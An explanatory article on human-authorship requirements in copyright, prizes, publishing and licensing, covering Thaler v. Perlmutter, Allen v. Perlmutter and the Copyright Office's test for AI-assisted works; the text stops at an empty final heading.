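# Human-authorship requirements in copyright, prizes, publishing and professional licensing

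## What human-authorship rules require and the reasons given for them

A human-authorship rule reserves a right, a prize, a credit or a permission for work done by a person. Institutions seldom had to state such rules when only people wrote novels, proved theorems or treated patients. After 2022, generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or computer code on request, came into wide public use. Copyright offices, prize committees, publishers, scientific journals and licensing boards have since had to decide whether words like "author" and "practitioner" can apply to a machine, or to a person who left most of the work to one.

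Institutions that require human authorship withhold different things when the requirement isn't met. Copyright law withholds the exclusive right to copy a work, so in the United States copyright does not stop anyone from reprinting purely AI-generated material. Book awards withhold a prize. A writer in Fortune (2026) describes keeping an AI-assisted book out of the awards of the review magazine Foreword because they barred AI-generated content, and winning a medal from the Independent Book Publishers Association, whose judges had read the book with its disclosure of AI use. Journals withhold a byline. Licensing boards withhold permission to practise, which is the harshest of the four because the other three leave the work lawful. An AI-generated novel can still be sold without copyright, but a company whose AI treats patients without the required permission may be breaking the law.

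### Status, contribution and disclosure

A status rule bars AI systems from being named as author, winner or licence holder. For example, the 2027 call for papers of STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, states that "all listed authors must be human". A contribution rule requires a person to have supplied enough of the work, whatever tools that person used. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) applied one in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, concluding that writing a prompt for an AI system does not, with current technology, make the user the author of the output. A disclosure rule permits AI use if people declare it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, tells authors to state which tool they used and for what purpose.

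A rule that just requires a human author excludes very little, because someone who only typed a request can still sign the result. The harder disputes are about what the person contributed. In US copyright law, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concerned whether a machine can be an author, and *Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns how much a person must add.

Institutions also combine these forms. STOC has both a status rule and a disclosure rule, but none of the changes its committee lists in *Explaining the New Policies* requires authors to do a minimum share of the work. The Copyright Office uses all three forms. It does not accept an AI system as an author or joint author, it looks for sufficient human expression, and it tells applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and to describe what the person contributed.

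Contribution rules need a line between AI-generated material, whose expression an AI system produced, and AI-assisted work, whose expression is a person's, made with some help from AI. Expression here means the particular words, images or sounds, as opposed to the idea behind them. The question is older than generative AI. In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, then head of the Copyright Office, asked whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship. The Copyright Office still draws the line there, and looks at how someone used a system, whatever the system is. A novelist who asks a chatbot for plot ideas and then writes the book has made an AI-assisted work. If the same novelist has the chatbot write chapter three, chapter three is AI-generated. The other chapters keep their copyright, and the Office has registered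 hundreds of mixed works on those terms. (Registration is its formal record of a copyright claim, which owners of US works usually need before they can sue.)

Other bodies are stricter. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books. Its *Human Authored Certification* requires the text to have been written by a person, with exceptions for minimal uses of AI such as spelling, grammar and research. The novel with one AI-generated chapter would qualify for partial copyright but not for the mark.

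### Whether the reasons depend on AI being worse than people

Institutions now apply these rules to systems that work at or above expert level in many fields. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest public model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with remaining gaps in taste and judgment. Those gaps still matter at work. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable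 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. It is therefore worth asking how much of each reason for a human-authorship rule would still hold if the gaps closed.

The argument from competence and safety would weaken most. States license doctors and lawyers to protect clients who cannot judge the quality of the service, and the US Supreme Court accepted that reason in 1889, when it upheld a state's medical licensing law in *Dent v. West Virginia*. The argument holds only while the licence holder does the job better or more safely than the alternative. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The test was a simulation (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better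 at Diagnosing*).

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla went further in September 2026. After reviewing hundreds of studies, they argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone would probably do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors, with or without AI. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of those studies were only simulations and that most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the exchange in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Better trials could answer Whyte's objection, and if they favored AI, competence would become an argument against requiring a doctor's involvement.

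Reward for merit has no single canonical source, and the phrase covers two aims. A jury may want to honour the best book, or it may want to honour a person for doing something difficult. The first aim gives a jury less and less reason to exclude AI. In the study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts. When the AI systems worked from prompts alone, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts six- to eightfold, while the general readers already rated the AI writing higher for quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that further training on high-quality books brought AI writing to expert level, and that writers sometimes chose it over human work without knowing its origin. These results don't affect the second aim, just as people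 still compete for the world chess title although programs have outplayed the best human players for decades. Copyright was never a reward for effort, and in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone* (1991) the Supreme Court refused to protect work for labour alone.

The incentive argument starts from the US Constitution, which empowers Congress to promote progress by giving authors exclusive rights in their writings for limited times. A machine needs no such inducement, however well it writes. "Computers don't need incentives; only people do," the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, told the Copyright Office. The law professor Ryan Abbott argued that AI-generated works should be protected too, because the public's interest outweighs any benefit to authors. The Office was unpersuaded. AI developers already have patents, trade secrets and the advantage of being first,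 and one of them, Hugging Face, reported that the hope of copyright in outputs drives very little innovation in the field. The incentive argument for protecting human works would weaken, though, if unprotected AI-generated works came to serve the public equally well, because the public would then get less in return for the exclusive rights it grants to people.

A different tradition treats a work as the expression of a person. Its best-known American source is *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), in which the defendant argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court held that the photographer was the author because he had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and draperies and evoked the desired expression. It described copyright as a man's right in the production of "his own genius or intellect". On that view, it doesn't matter whether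 an AI system can make an equally good picture, since the value lies in where the work came from. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports interviews with 21 writers who, after being told that they had preferred AI text, moved the purpose of writing away from aesthetic quality and toward process and intention. Their change of criterion looks convenient, although the Court had settled on much the same one in 1884, long before machines could write.

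Journals most often give responsibility as their reason for requiring human authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It explains that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow welcomed STOC's return to named authors on similar grounds in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. A system that never made a mistake would still be unable to take responsibility in this sense, unless legislators gave it some legal standing. The ICMJE adds a less durable reason, which is that AI output can sound authoritative and be wrong, incomplete or biased. The responsibility argument requires somebody to answer for the work,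 but that person need not have made it. Courts already hold companies liable for products that no single employee designed.

An author's signature means little, however, if the author does not understand the paper. STOC's committee says that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area, and it doubts that people who do so could answer questions about their results or name the natural next steps. It therefore requires each submission to the 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the paper. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of the same problem. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and an attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.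 Stronger AI systems will probably widen the gap between what mathematicians know to be true and what they understand, unless the systems become equally good at explaining. Even then, people could understand results they had no part in finding, so the concern for understanding is a reason to test what authors understand rather than measure what they contributed.

Protecting livelihoods becomes more urgent as AI improves, because bad imitations take little income from anyone. The Authors Guild warned the Copyright Office that the "creative middle class professions" would be "drowned out and decimated", and Universal Music Group said that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. The Office shares the worry because authors who cannot earn a living will produce fewer works, leaving society poorer. That link to the public interest is the weak part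 of the argument, because if AI systems supplied works of equal value, the loss would fall mainly on the authors. Protecting them would still be a respectable aim, but it would be labour policy, which fits poorly in a copyright system whose stated purpose is progress.

Conferences and journals also face a related problem with the number of submissions. The STOC conference drew about 800 in each of the two previous years. For 2027, it limited each author to five papers and posted every paper publicly, but it still lists 1,665 submissions. Its committee also fears a mass of mediocre papers. Better AI models would ease that fear, but they wouldn't reduce the time reviewers need.

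A final reason is that audiences may want to know whether a person or an AI system wrote what they are reading. The Authors Guild holds that readers have a right to know this, and its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Literary Hub that "reading is about human connection". Readers could once recognize AI writing by its clumsy prose, but many of the 21 interviewed writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and ordinary readers are unlikely to do better. The wish to know grows stronger as AI improves, but an honest label satisfies it, so it gives a publisher no reason to refuse an AI-written book.

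These are all expectations, and institutions may behave otherwise. A rule that is actually based on competence should loosen as evidence of AI skill accumulates, while one based on responsibility should stay the same and should not be a problem for anyone willing to sign and answer for the work. If an institution tightens its rule as AI improves, the more likely motive is concern about livelihoods or the volume of submissions, whatever the official explanation.

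| Reason | Once AI does the task as well as a person | What it best supports | Where it matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence and safety | Weakens, and may reverse | Status rule for licences | Medicine, therapy, law |
| Reward for merit | Weakens if the prize is for the best work; holds if it is for a person's achievement | Contribution rule | Literary, film, music and mathematics prizes |
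| Incentives to create | Holds against AI as a rights holder | Status and contribution rules | Copyright |
| Expression of a person | Holds | Contribution rule | Copyright, literature |
| Responsibility | Holds unless the law changes | Status rule | Journals, law, medicine |
| Human understanding | Probably grows | Tests of what authors grasp | Mathematics, computer science |
| Livelihoods | Grows, with a weaker link to the public's interest | Contribution rule | Screenwriting, music, publishing |
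| Venues facing a flood of work | Grows | Caps on submissions | Conferences, preprint servers |
| The audience's wish to know | Grows | Disclosure rule | Books, journalism |

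## Thaler v. Perlmutter and the machine as author

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is the leading American case on whether a machine can be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He applied to register the picture on 3 November 2018, according to a Copyright Office decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, though the appeal court later gave the date as May 2019. On the form he named the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the claimant, and he gave "ownership of the machine" as the reason the copyright should pass to him.

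The Office refused to register the picture in August 2019, and refused again in March 2020 and February 2022 after Thaler asked it to reconsider. Each time, it said that no human had created the work. Thaler confirmed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the rule was unconstitutional and that court opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle the status of a computer's output. The Office had relied on *Burrow-Giles*, an 1884 case about photography.

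### The district court, and earlier claims for animals and spirits

Thaler then sued Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office as Register of Copyrights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided on 18 August 2023, Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Office and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The Copyright Act of 1909 had let only a "person" secure copyright, and Howell found no sign that Congress wanted to change this when it passed the current Act in 1976. She also reasoned that copyright is meant to encourage people to create, and that non-human actors need no such encouragement.

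Courts had already heard claims involving animals, plants and spirits. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a crested macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. The ruling was strictly about who may sue, but the judges relied on words in the Act such as "children" and "widow", as the appeals court in Thaler's case later did. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), another appeals court refused copyright in a garden because its form came from the forces of nature, although a person had planned the first planting.

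The spirit cases are closer to AI because a person helped produce each text. *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) concerned a book that supposedly contained the words of celestial beings. The court upheld the copyright because people had chosen the questions for the beings and had selected and arranged the answers. A New York court did the same in 2000 for a book that a woman believed a "Voice" had dictated to her, because she and two collaborators had revised and edited her notes. The claimant in *Oliver v. St. Germain Foundation* (1941), who said that a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan had dictated letters to him, lost because he had not accused the defendant of copying his own style or arrangement. The judges did not need to decide whether the spirits existed, because they accepted each claimant's account of where the words came from and looked for what a person had added.

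Howell likewise held Thaler to what he had told the Copyright Office, that the machine worked autonomously. In court he said for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", but she would not consider this, because a court reviewing an agency's decision looks only at the facts the agency had. She also saw no need to decide how a copyright might have passed from the machine to its owner, since no copyright had ever existed.

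### The appeal court's reading of the statute

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia unanimously upheld that result on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) rested on narrower grounds than Howell's. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so she examined whether the provisions that use the word, or that mention machines, would make sense if a machine could be an author.

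| What the Act provides | What the court inferred | Would more capable AI change this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists (section 201) | Authors can own property; machines cannot | No, lawmakers decide who can own property |
| Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years (section 302) | Machines do not have lives in this sense | No |
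| After an author's death, the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the power to end earlier transfers (section 203) | Machines have no spouses or heirs | No |
| An owner must sign a document to transfer copyright (section 204) | Machines have no signature and no legal capacity to give one | No, unless the law recognized a machine's signature |
| Unpublished works qualify whatever the author's nationality or domicile (section 104) | Machines have neither | No |
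| Joint authors intend to merge their contributions into one work (section 101) | Machines "lack minds and do not intend anything" | Possibly |
| Machines appear as devices that assist authors, with owners who maintain and repair them (section 117 and others) | Machines are tools | No, this depends on the wording of the Act |

Most of these points prove little on their own. Many authors die without a spouse or children, and Millett acknowledged that an author needs neither children nor a domicile. She also conceded that authors have not always needed the ability to own property, since married women in the nineteenth century wrote works that qualified for copyright even though the law barred them from owning it. That concession is hard to reconcile with her first argument, that an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author. She answered that the provisions should be considered together.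 Humans have all the attributes that the Act assumes in an author and machines have none, so she concluded that the Act as a whole is best read as requiring a human author. This is a reasonable way to read a statute, but it is better evidence that Congress had people in mind in 1976 than that it had decided to exclude everything else.

The second part of her argument helps to fill that gap. Abraham Kaminstein's question about the computer as an "assisting instrument", the Office's first statement on machines as authors, appeared in his annual report for fiscal 1965, published in 1966. In 1973 the Office's practice manual required works to "owe their origin to a human agent". In 1974 Congress created CONTU, a commission on new technology and copyright. Summaries of its meetings before the Act passed record no member suggesting that a computer could be an author. In its 1978 final report, the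 commission compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. Millett concluded that the meaning of "author" was well settled by 1976 and that Congress had adopted it.

"Well settled" slightly overstates the support from one annual report, a manual and a commission that reported two years after the Act. Kaminstein wrote that "difficult questions of authorship are emerging", but the difficulty he saw was in telling whether a person or a machine had conceived a work. He took for granted that authorship required a person to have conceived it. The history therefore supports a status rule fairly well but helps much less with a contribution rule.

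Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, objected in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that silence from Congress proves nothing. He also argued that courts no longer have to defer to agencies' interpretations, as the Supreme Court held in 2024. The second objection is weak, because Millett cited the same ruling and said her court was exercising its own judgment. She used the Office's practice as evidence of what a word had meant.

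### Thaler's replies

Thaler's most serious reply was that the Act already allows authors that are not human. When employees create something as part of their job, the Act calls it a work made for hire, and the employer "is considered the author". Abbott argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that companies have been authors on this basis for over a century. Millett's answer relied on the word "considered". She reasoned that a human being creates the work and the law instantly transfers the author's position to the employer. On her account, Congress took care never to use the word "author" by itself for anything that is not human.

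In his reply brief, Abbott cited a counterexample from the Act's definition of a "United States work", which includes some works whose authors are all "legal entities" with headquarters in the country. This weakens Millett's point about wording but helps Thaler very little, because these entities are presumably employers, whom the Act elsewhere treats as authors, and the Creativity Machine is not a legal entity. Abbott also relied on the definition of an anonymous work, which includes the words "no natural person is identified as author". The full definition depends on whether the published copies name a person, so it fits a book whose human author chooses to remain anonymous.

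Thaler also invoked the employment rule directly, arguing that the machine was his employee. The Office had already replied that he had no contract with the machine. Millett gave a more basic reason, that a work made for hire must still be a work of authorship, so a human being has to create it. In January 2026 the government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) added that a machine can neither take a job nor sign an agreement.

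His alternative was accession, an old principle of property law under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. Abbott traced its use for books to a sixth-century Irish king, who supposedly ruled that "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy". Sauer and colleagues pointed out that owning the machine might give Thaler any physical prints it produced, but the Act separates ownership of an object from ownership of the copyright. Someone who buys a painting doesn't usually acquire the right to sell posters of it. The analogy also assumes that a copyright exists, which was the point in dispute.

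Thaler's argument that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative AI was harder to dismiss. Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, but Thaler was worried about the people behind them. Her better answer was that people can still obtain copyright in works they make with AI assistance. How far that addresses his concern depends on how much a person has to contribute, a question the court left for other cases, such as *Allen v. Perlmutter*. If the Copyright Office is right that prompts alone are not enough, many users will get no protection for what their systems produce. Millett added that if the rule did reduce the supply of original work, it would be for Congress to respond.

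### How much the ruling depends on what machines can do

The holding is almost entirely about the meaning of a statute, and progress in AI doesn't change what Congress meant in 1976. The commission's description of a computer that does only what people direct it to do no longer fits the technology, because nobody specifies the sentences that a modern language model writes. But the description can still show how people understood authorship at the time, which is why the court cited it.

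Millett made the factual claims that machines have no minds or intentions and that they do not respond to incentives. Both are open to argument. An AI agent that plans a long project and adjusts its plan as it works has something that works like intention, whether or not it has a mind. But intention matters to only one of the seven provisions, and she said that no single provision was decisive. She also allowed that people might one day build machines that respond to economic incentives. Her example of a more advanced machine was Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry" but whose intelligence is comparable to a human being's. She left such cases to Congress and the Copyright Office.

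An AI system that wrote better novels than any living person would therefore not be an author under the current Act. Congress could change that by amending the definitions, but the Copyright Office advised against legislation in its January 2025 report.

### What the courts left open

Thaler took the case to the Supreme Court in October 2025, with support from academics including the law professor Lawrence Lessig (Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues, 2025, *Brief of Amici Curiae*). The Court declined to hear it on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the appeal decision in force but is not a ruling on the merits. Courts elsewhere in the country do not have to follow that decision.

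The appeal court expressly avoided deciding whether the Constitution itself requires human authors, as the Copyright Office had argued. The Constitution allows Congress to grant copyright to "Authors". If that word covers only people, an ordinary amendment to the Copyright Act could not make a machine an author. Congress might still be able to create another kind of right under its power over commerce, which is the basis of federal trade mark law.

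The courts also never decided whether Thaler himself was the author because he had built and used the machine. Howell held that he had waived that argument by not raising it with the Office, and on appeal he challenged her finding in a single sentence, which Millett judged too little. Abbott later protested that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional" authorship and had told the Office that he was the machine's programmer and user. This objection has some merit, since a person can shape a work by building the system that makes it. But Thaler had also described the picture as created autonomously, and he argued in his petition that the case suited Supreme Court review precisely because it involved no dispute over how much a human had done. Those positions were hard to reconcile with a claim that he was the author himself.

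A commentary on the appeal ruling, Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, predicted that the practical effect would be "thin", because the law would treat the user as the author in name. Millett's wording leaves the rule open to this criticism. She said that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", and almost every AI-generated picture has such a person. If Thaler had put his own name on the form in 2018 and not mentioned the machine, the Office would probably have had no reason to look further.

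The criticism is right about the status rule, but the Office has also refused to register AI-generated material when the application named a human author, as it did with the images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. This check is weak because it depends on applicants to say what they did, which examiners can't reliably tell from a finished picture. According to Abbott, companies can even register works made for hire without disclosing any person's involvement. A false or incomplete account is most likely to come out if the owner sues for copying, because the defendant then has a motive to find out how the work was made. If the work never reaches a court, a dishonest applicant may well get the benefits of registration that Thaler was refused because he was candid.

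### AI systems as inventors

Thaler ran a parallel campaign in patent law with an AI system called DABUS, which he named as an inventor. (*The Final Word?*, by the lawyer Jacob Schneider (2026), also credits DABUS with the picture in the copyright case, although the courts called its maker the Creativity Machine.) In the United States he lost in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The Patent Act was less favourable to him than the Copyright Act because it defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. American patent law also has no equivalent of the work made for hire. A company can own a patent but can't be the inventor, so Thaler could not point to corporate inventors.

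The US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention. This test has the same weakness as the copyright rule, since examiners will seldom know whether the idea came from the applicant or the software.

The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's British patent applications in December 2023. It held that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced. The argument that whoever owns the cow owns the calf therefore failed there too. The judges remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

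## Allen v. Perlmutter and how much a person must contribute

On 21 September 2022, Jason Allen, an artist in Colorado, applied to register "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture he had made with Midjourney, an AI system that turns written descriptions into images. Unlike Thaler, he named himself as the author, and he did not mention Midjourney on the form. His case depends on the contribution rule, which the courts did not address in Thaler's case.

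The omission might have gone unnoticed, but Allen's picture had become the first AI-generated image to win an award at the Colorado State Fair, and the national press had covered it. An examiner at the Copyright Office asked him for his prompts. He declined, comparing the request to explaining a magic trick, but described his method. His account is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He entered prompts at least 624 times, on matters such as subject, genre, tone, use of colour, composition and period style. Each time, Midjourney produced a grid of four images. He eventually picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations and accepted one of those. He then enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust cosmetic details, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

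The examiner thought that Allen had contributed some authorship to the image and offered to consider registering that part if he added a brief disclaimer excluding the AI-generated material from his claim. Allen refused because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Office rejected the application and upheld the rejection both times he asked it to reconsider.

Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024 and hired Thaler's lawyer in April 2025. He asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 25 August 2025, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him nine days later, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Office answered with a cross-motion on 16 January 2026. Judge William Martinez does not appear to have ruled, since the case log in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed nothing after the Office's January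 filing as of June 2026.

### The camera comparison

Allen argues that Midjourney is to him what the camera was to earlier artists. His main authority is *Burrow-Giles*, the 1884 case about Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde, in which the Supreme Court accepted that copyright could cover photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author". Allen reads this to mean that copyright depends on the conception. He says he had a picture in mind and worked towards it through hundreds of prompts, and that a machine carried it out.

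The Copyright Office agrees with Allen that using a machine makes no difference to authorship and that an author need not physically make the work. It never called the picture unoriginal, and it treats the State Fair award as irrelevant because, under its practice manual, examiners must ignore artistic merit.

The parties disagree over whether Allen supplied expression or only ideas. The Supreme Court said in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989) that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". Sarony did that by arranging the costume, the draperies, the light and the pose. In the Office's view, Allen supplied the ideas and Midjourney translated them. The Office compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

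Appeal courts have drawn this line before in disputes between people. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled maps and gave a printer detailed directions for combining them. He could be the author of the result because the printer only had to transcribe what he had already worked out. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a home builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished architectural drawings, but lost his claim to be an author of them. As Allen describes his prompts, his role was much closer to the builder's than to the map compiler's.

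The Office supports this with evidence about the software. Midjourney told users to write short, simple sentences and warned that the system would randomize whatever they left out. It also warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve images that shared a green ceramic owl but little else. Another user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears. Midjourney produced four bunnies, of which several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

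Allen replies that photographers also depend on luck and that chance has never ruled out copyright. The Office had already addressed this argument in its January 2025 report. It accepted that a Jackson Pollock painting, or a photograph that a wild animal happens to step into, still has a human author, and said that the issue is the degree of control rather than the predictability of the outcome. Its brief against Allen relies heavily on unpredictable images of owls and bunnies, which is in slight tension with the report, but the two positions are compatible. Pollock could not predict where each drop would land, but he chose the paint and moved his own arm, and nobody else was making decisions about the canvas. When Midjourney varies the subject, lighting and composition at once, its user is not making those decisions.

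*Burrow-Giles* supports the Office less than its brief suggests. The Court considered Sarony the author partly because he was "suggesting and evoking the desired expression", but Wilde produced that expression. Allen also cites the legal scholar Christine Haight Farley, who wrote that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. If so, the photographer in the founding case on machines and authorship may have mostly given instructions. The Office answers that the Court never considered the assistants. This is correct as a matter of precedent, but it doesn't explain why directing a human crew should count for more than directing software. A better answer is that Sarony could see the scene and correct any detail before he took the picture, whereas Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again.

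The closest question in the case is whether Allen's 624 attempts amount to control. According to *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, Allen has argued that they were deliberate steps towards an image in his mind. The Office says that nothing in the record indicates that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. Both may be true, because Allen could have learned from each failure how to word the next prompt even though the system started afresh every time. But that is evidence of skill and effort, which the Supreme Court said in *Feist* do not earn copyright. He might have shown more than that by producing the prompts and comparing them with the image. But he kept the prompts secret and so gave up his best evidence, because, like Thaler, he can't add new facts in court.

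Allen argues as a fallback that artists can adopt an accident as their own work. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), an appeal court remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could keep the variation and copyright it. The Copyright Office replies that the slip is still the engraver's own, which seems right. Allen concedes that picking one shell off a beach may not make someone its owner.

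The ruling may settle less than either side wants. Martinez will interpret the word "author" himself, but courts defer to the Office on how it applies the law to a particular application. He could also decide the case on the disclaimer alone, by holding that the picture contains more than a trivial amount of material Allen did not author. That would leave open how much control would have made Allen the author. The Office says that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for it to reconsider.

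### One picture under the Office's test

The Copyright Office's report now explains the test that Allen failed more fully. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) summarizes the rule that copyright covers AI output only where a person "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can do this by supplying the system with their own material that remains visible in the output, by creatively selecting and arranging AI-generated pieces, or by creatively modifying the output. With current systems, prompts alone don't qualify.

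As an example, the Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, lists details that the prompt left open and the system filled in: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and facial expression, some clothes under the robe and an out-of-place human hand. Someone who typed that prompt could not claim copyright in any of the picture. Running the prompt another fifty times would not change this, because in the Office's phrase the user is only "re-rolling the dice".

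Suppose the user instead draws the cat by hand and uploads the drawing with the prompt. The artist Kris Kashtanova made the image "Rose Enigma" in a similar way, giving an AI system a drawing of a mask with roses growing from it. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that remained visible, such as the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems. Kashtanova disclaimed the realistic three-dimensional rendering and the lighting. The user would likewise have a claim to the cat's outline and pose, but not to the fur the AI rendered.

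The user might then rebuild the picture piece by piece, generating several pipes and choosing one, then doing the same for the newspaper and the unwanted hand. Kent Keirsey, head of the AI image company Invoke, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" in roughly this way, with about 35 rounds of selecting a region and having AI refill it. The Office registered the work in January 2025. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, but not the individual pieces.

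That result is not entirely satisfying next to Allen's. Keirsey made about 35 choices within one picture and got a registration for its arrangement, while Allen wrote 624 prompts for whole pictures and got no registration for the image he accepted. There is a real legal distinction, because Keirsey's choices determined how the parts of his image fit together. But an artist who knows the rule can satisfy it by changing software settings, without necessarily having a clearer idea of the picture or putting more into it than Allen did.

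Painting over the cat in Photoshop gives the user a claim to the changes if they are creative enough. The user might also put the cat in a comic book, as Kashtanova did with Midjourney images in "Zarya of the Dawn". Kashtanova registered the whole book without disclosing the use of Midjourney. When the Office found out, it began cancelling the registration and then issued a narrower one, which covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected the images and arranged them with the words. Copyright would therefore not stop a rival from printing a picture of Zarya on a mug, but it would stop them from reprinting the comic.

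This works against many artists, because the look of a character is often what sells, and it's the part they are most likely to lose protection for under the test.

### How registration works, and what catches a false claim

Registrations for works that mix human and AI-generated material grew from hundreds in January 2025 to more than 6,000 by 21 April 2026, as Schliep (2026) reported in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*. Three weeks later, Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Copyright Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which applicants disclaimed AI-generated material, and that it planned to issue more guidance on disclaimers later in the year.

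These numbers are small. The Office registered 415,780 claims in fiscal 2025, so even if all 7,000 had come in that year, they would be less than 2 per cent of the total. The numbers are low partly because applicants need not disclose trivial amounts of AI-generated material, or AI tools that only helped them with their own expression, and people who generate pictures in bulk may never register them. But given how many people now write and draw with AI, many applicants are probably leaving it out, either on purpose or because they do not know they must disclose it.

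The Copyright Office will seldom notice a false statement on an application. Knowingly making one is a crime, but the maximum fine is only $2,500.

The more serious risk is an infringement suit, in which the defendant can demand drafts, prompts and account records. The certificate creates a rebuttable presumption that the copyright is valid and the stated facts are true. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, an inaccurate certificate fails only if the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The judge must ask the Register about the second point. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created.

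This happens rarely. Perlmutter said that the Office had answered seven such requests from courts in two years, including those about alleged misstatements of every kind. The Supreme Court also held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that a registration can survive an honest mistake about the law, just as it can survive one about the facts. Someone who believed that 600 prompts made them an author could plausibly claim such a mistake, at least until the courts have decided Allen's case.

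### What better systems do to the test

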